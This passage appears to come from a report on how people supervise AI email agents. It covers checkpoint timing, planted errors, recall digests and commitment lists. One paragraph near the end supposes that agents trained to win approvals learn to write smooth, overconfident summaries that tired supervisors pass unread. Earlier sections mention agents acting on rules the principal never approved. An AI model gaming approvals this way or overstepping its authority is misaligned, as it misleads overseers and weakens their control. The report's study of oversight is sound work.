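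Because people dislike these questions, she should keep them for messages where a mistake is expensive. Suppose each question takes her 30 seconds, which costs $0.25 at $30 an hour. With the more reliable agent in the earlier example, 0.2% of legal notices contain an error that would cost $2,000, so the expected loss is $4 per notice. The question is worth asking if it makes her at least about six percentage points more likely to catch the error. For a routine reply, where an error costs $200, the question would have to make her 63 points more likely to catch it at the same error rate, which is implausible.

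### Choosing when to ask for confirmation

An agent that handles a long task could ask for approval after every step, only at the end, or at selected points in between. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, worked out which points would save the user the most time. They first watched eight people supervise existing agents. The participants usually looked at the final result. If it was wrong, they went back through the steps to find the first mistake, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while it redid everything from there.

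The researchers turned this pattern into a calculation. For each possible next checkpoint, the expected time to finish is roughly:

time to check + chance that all is well × time for the remaining steps + chance of an error × (time to find, correct and redo the faulty part + time for the remaining steps)

The software works backwards from the end of the task and finds the checkpoint with the lowest total at each stage. More checks take more time even when nothing is wrong, but they limit how much work an early mistake can spoil.

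Suppose an agent takes 20 seconds over each of ten steps and gets the second one wrong. A user who checks only at the end waits 180 seconds while the agent redoes nine steps. A user who also checks after the fifth step waits 80 seconds while it redoes four. If the mistake comes at the ninth step instead, both users wait 40 seconds while it redoes two steps, so the extra check saves no time.

In the main experiment, 48 people supervised a simulated agent that filled shopping carts, edited pictures and played a cooking game. Each person tried both the calculated checkpoints and a single check at the end. The checkpoints cut the average time per task by about 14%, from 265 seconds to 229, and 81% of people preferred them. The checkpoints saved about 29% of the time when the error came early and almost none when it came in the middle, and they slightly lengthened the task when it came late. Each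 check was also quicker because people had fewer steps to think about.

None of the tasks involved mail, and Zhou and colleagues did not measure what people remembered or understood. The simulated agent also had only about a one in three chance of completing a whole task correctly. The calculation yields fewer checks as agents improve. It counts only the user's time, so a very reliable agent might never stop to ask about a ten-day extension, even though the manager needs to know about it on Friday. The researchers suggest that future versions account for factors besides time, such as money and embarrassment, and always require a check before high-stakes actions.

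Later messages in a thread build on earlier ones, so if the agent misreads a request on Tuesday, every reminder and ledger entry after that may repeat the mistake. A check just before a new commitment goes out is therefore more useful than a check on the acknowledgement that follows. If a manager approves the message granting an extension and lets the agent send everything else, she has to read only one message, and she sees the new date before it goes out. She may still have forgotten the date by Friday, so the check helps most with reading it and stopping a bad promise.

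### Planting errors on purpose

Airport security staff search for weapons that almost never appear. To keep them alert and measure their performance, airports use software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and afterwards tells the screener that the weapon was a test.

Laboratory research explains why this might help. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in 100 did. In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007), Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues found that when targets were rare, people became less willing to report them rather than less able to see them. Several remedies failed, but a short burst of practice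 with many targets and immediate feedback kept people more willing to report targets once they were rare again.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) proposes planting errors, called canaries, in an AI agent's work too. If a supervisor misses them, an employer can call for a break, a change of task or more training. The paper does not test this proposal.

Planted errors could also give the manager a reason to act on her doubts. In the earlier example with five bad notices in 1,000, only about one doubt in 14 was correct. If the software added 25 planted errors, she would have about 24 correct doubts and 50 mistaken ones, so nearly one in three would be correct. The drawbacks are the time she would spend on errors that were never going to reach a tenant and her irritation at being deliberately tricked.

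Planted errors also have to resemble the real ones. If they are all misspelt names and impossible sums, she will only get better at spotting those. To plant an error that depends on context, the software would need a record of a real commitment, such as flat 12's extension, and would have to write a notice that ignores it. But software with that record could compare every notice with it and warn her of any conflict. Planted errors make most sense as a test of whether she is still reading, and the software must stop any that she approves from being sent.

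### Recalling commitments before reading the digest

Many agents send a daily or weekly digest. A principal who reads "Gave flat 12 ten more days" learns about the extension, but she may forget it within hours. She might remember it longer if the digest prompted her to list the promises still open before showing her the answers.

The idea comes from research on retrieval practice, which means strengthening a memory by trying to recall it. Roediger and Karpicke (2006), in *Test-Enhanced Learning*, had students read short passages and then either reread them or write down what they could remember. Five minutes later, the students who had reread a passage recalled slightly more (81% against 75%). A week later they recalled 42%, while those who had written down what they remembered recalled 56%. In a second experiment, students who read a passage repeatedly were more confident that they would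 remember it but remembered less after a week.

Days will probably pass between the manager's digest and the notice, and recall practice has the advantage after a delay that long. But the students were learning a coherent text, while a digest is a list of unrelated small promises. They also took the final test without the text, whereas the manager can look things up. Nobody appears to have compared the two kinds of digest for email.

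A similar gain would help only a little. If her chance of remembering the agent's promises rose from 30% to 44%, she would stop about 20 bad notices in 100 instead of 15. She can't recall a promise until she has read about it, so the first digest after a promise can only inform her. She also needs to see the right answers afterwards, because someone who relies on a record may remember the gist but confidently give the wrong number of days.

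The questions should cover only commitments that are still open and could affect a later decision. Recalling eight of these might take two minutes a day, whereas recalling every message the agent answered would take much longer and bring back the work she delegated. She may well find the exercise annoying, as other people do when they have to think before seeing an answer. The students' misplaced confidence suggests that she may also prefer the digest she learns less from.

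### Linking each commitment to its message

All of these measures ask the principal to pay more attention or remember more. A list of commitments requires less of her, because it makes the fact easy to find. For flat 12, an entry might contain the following:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Commitment | Rent due 5 November, now due 15 November |
| Made to | Tenant, flat 12 |
| Made by | Agent, 3 November, under the standing rule on late payment |
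| Principal's approval | Approved the rule in March; has not seen this message |
| Status | Open until the rent arrives |
| Source | Link to the sentence in the sent message |

A list of commitments records what the agent promised a tenant, whereas an ordinary log records only that it answered a message about rent. The manager can search the list by tenant, and an entry is no longer shown as open once the tenant pays. The software can also show the entry beside any later message to the same person. In the earlier calculation, showing the promise next to the notice raised the number of errors she caught from 15 in 100 to 34, a larger gain than any plausible improvement in her memory would produce. She still has to open the notice and see that the dates conflict.

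The link to the original message matters because an agent can record a promise wrongly, and people readily accept false entries in their own records. Research on explanations suggests that the link also has to be quick to use. In five studies with a total of 731 people, reported in *AI Watchdog*, explanations reduced reliance on wrong AI answers only when checking an explanation took less effort than solving the problem. A link to the sentence containing "15 November" meets that condition, but a link to a thread of 40 messages may not.

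The approval field deals with a different error, in which the agent acts on a rule the principal never accepted. A similar record helped reduce unauthorised actions in the tests described earlier. The field would also show the manager whether she had approved the rule on late payment or had just not answered the agent's suggestion.

A missing entry is harder to deal with than a wrong one because nothing on the screen shows that it is missing. If the agent treats the extension as small talk and leaves it out, the manager may trust the list more than she would have trusted her own vague memory. She can estimate how often this happens by opening a few sent messages each week and checking whether their promises are on the list. Having a second AI extract commitments from the sent mail would take her less time, but it might make the same mistakes as the first.

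Software could use such a list to check the notice against open commitments before anyone sees it. That would protect the tenant even if the manager never learned about the extension. But she would also depend on the list for this check, so its omissions would do more harm.

### Designing for the person who supervises

Mitchell and colleagues argue that these measures should be a standard part of building and using agents. Supervising an agent requires attention, knowledge of the task and an understanding of what the agent is doing. But agents produce more material than people can review, and frequent approval requests wear people out. As Bainbridge warned, supervisors also lose practice at the task itself. Supervising therefore weakens the abilities it requires, and Mitchell and colleagues conclude that companies shouldn't assume a person can supervise an agent just because that person has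 a button to stop it.

The paper adds that weak supervision could affect the agents themselves. If a company trains its agents to win approvals, an agent that writes smooth, confident summaries may earn more of them from tired people than one that mentions its doubts. Later versions would then write messages that are even easier to approve without thinking. The paper presents this loop as a possibility and does not show that it has happened with any agent.

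Many experiments have found that people miss failures while they watch automation. The paper's claim that using AI causes a lasting decline in thinking is much less certain, and rests partly on ambiguous brain recordings from the small essay-writing study. The case for better approval screens doesn't depend on that claim. A manager with healthy judgement can still approve a notice because she doesn't know about the extension.

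The paper proposes what developers should build and what employers should do. It argues for these proposals but reports no experiments, though other researchers have tested some of the ideas.

| Proposal | Tests so far |
|---|---|
| Record one's own view before seeing the agent's | Reduced overreliance in one online experiment; three related techniques failed with psychiatric risk |
| Answer a question about assumptions before approving | Reduced reliance on faulty AI plans and drafts |
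| Review a finished unit of work instead of every step | Well-timed checks saved time in simulated tasks; no test of awareness |
| Plant known errors | Related evidence from visual search; no test on an agent's messages |
| Do the task regularly without AI | One flight simulation found better monitoring and a similar study found no clear effect; neither measured lasting skill |
| Track whether people stop asking for more information when stakes rise | New proposal, untested |
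| Track whether the agent's style changes as people tire | New proposal, untested |
| Take breaks, rotate tasks and separate the supervisor from whoever benefits | Drawn from other kinds of work; the paper reports no test with agents |

The paper addresses the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. It argues that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise. This distinction is fair for automatic sending and long tasks, but weaker for a single drafted reply, which the manager can judge much as she would a web page.

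They also accept that tracking how long people spend on each approval is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could use the data to assess performance. The measurements are hard to interpret. A manager whose reviews get shorter may have stopped reading, or she may have learned correctly that her agent seldom makes mistakes with rent reminders. Some of the proposals assume a large organisation. A landlord who works alone can take a break, but she can't rotate the job or have one person check the notices and another collect the rent.

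### Matching the measures to the degree of delegation

The manager doesn't need every measure at once. A recall exercise is of little use if she still writes her own replies, and a question that appears before she sees a draft can't help if her agent sends messages automatically. The choices in the last table are likewise inferred from how each measure works. Warnings that lower trust in a saved record and displays that help people find errors faster could be added to any of these measures, but neither has reliably led people to reject wrong entries or answers.

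| Degree | Measures that fit best | Step they help with | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | A commitment list that also covers requests the agent filtered out; a weekly look at a few hidden messages | Reading, looking up | No direct test | A few minutes a week |
| Drafting | Answers typed beside each request, with dates and sums left blank; whole conversations taken back at intervals | Reading, remembering | Reply tools tested on email for speed and quality, not memory; mixed results for taking work back | Some of the time that drafting saves |
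| Approval | The relevant commitment shown beside the draft; for expensive messages, a question before the draft appears; occasional planted errors | Looking up, noticing | Mixed results for questions in other tasks; planted errors supported only by visual search | Annoyance and slower approvals |
| Automatic sending | A linked commitment list; a digest that asks for open commitments first; a pause before any new kind of promise | Reading, remembering, looking up | Recall practice tested on texts; timed checks tested on other tasks for speed | A few minutes a day, and some replies that wait for an answer |
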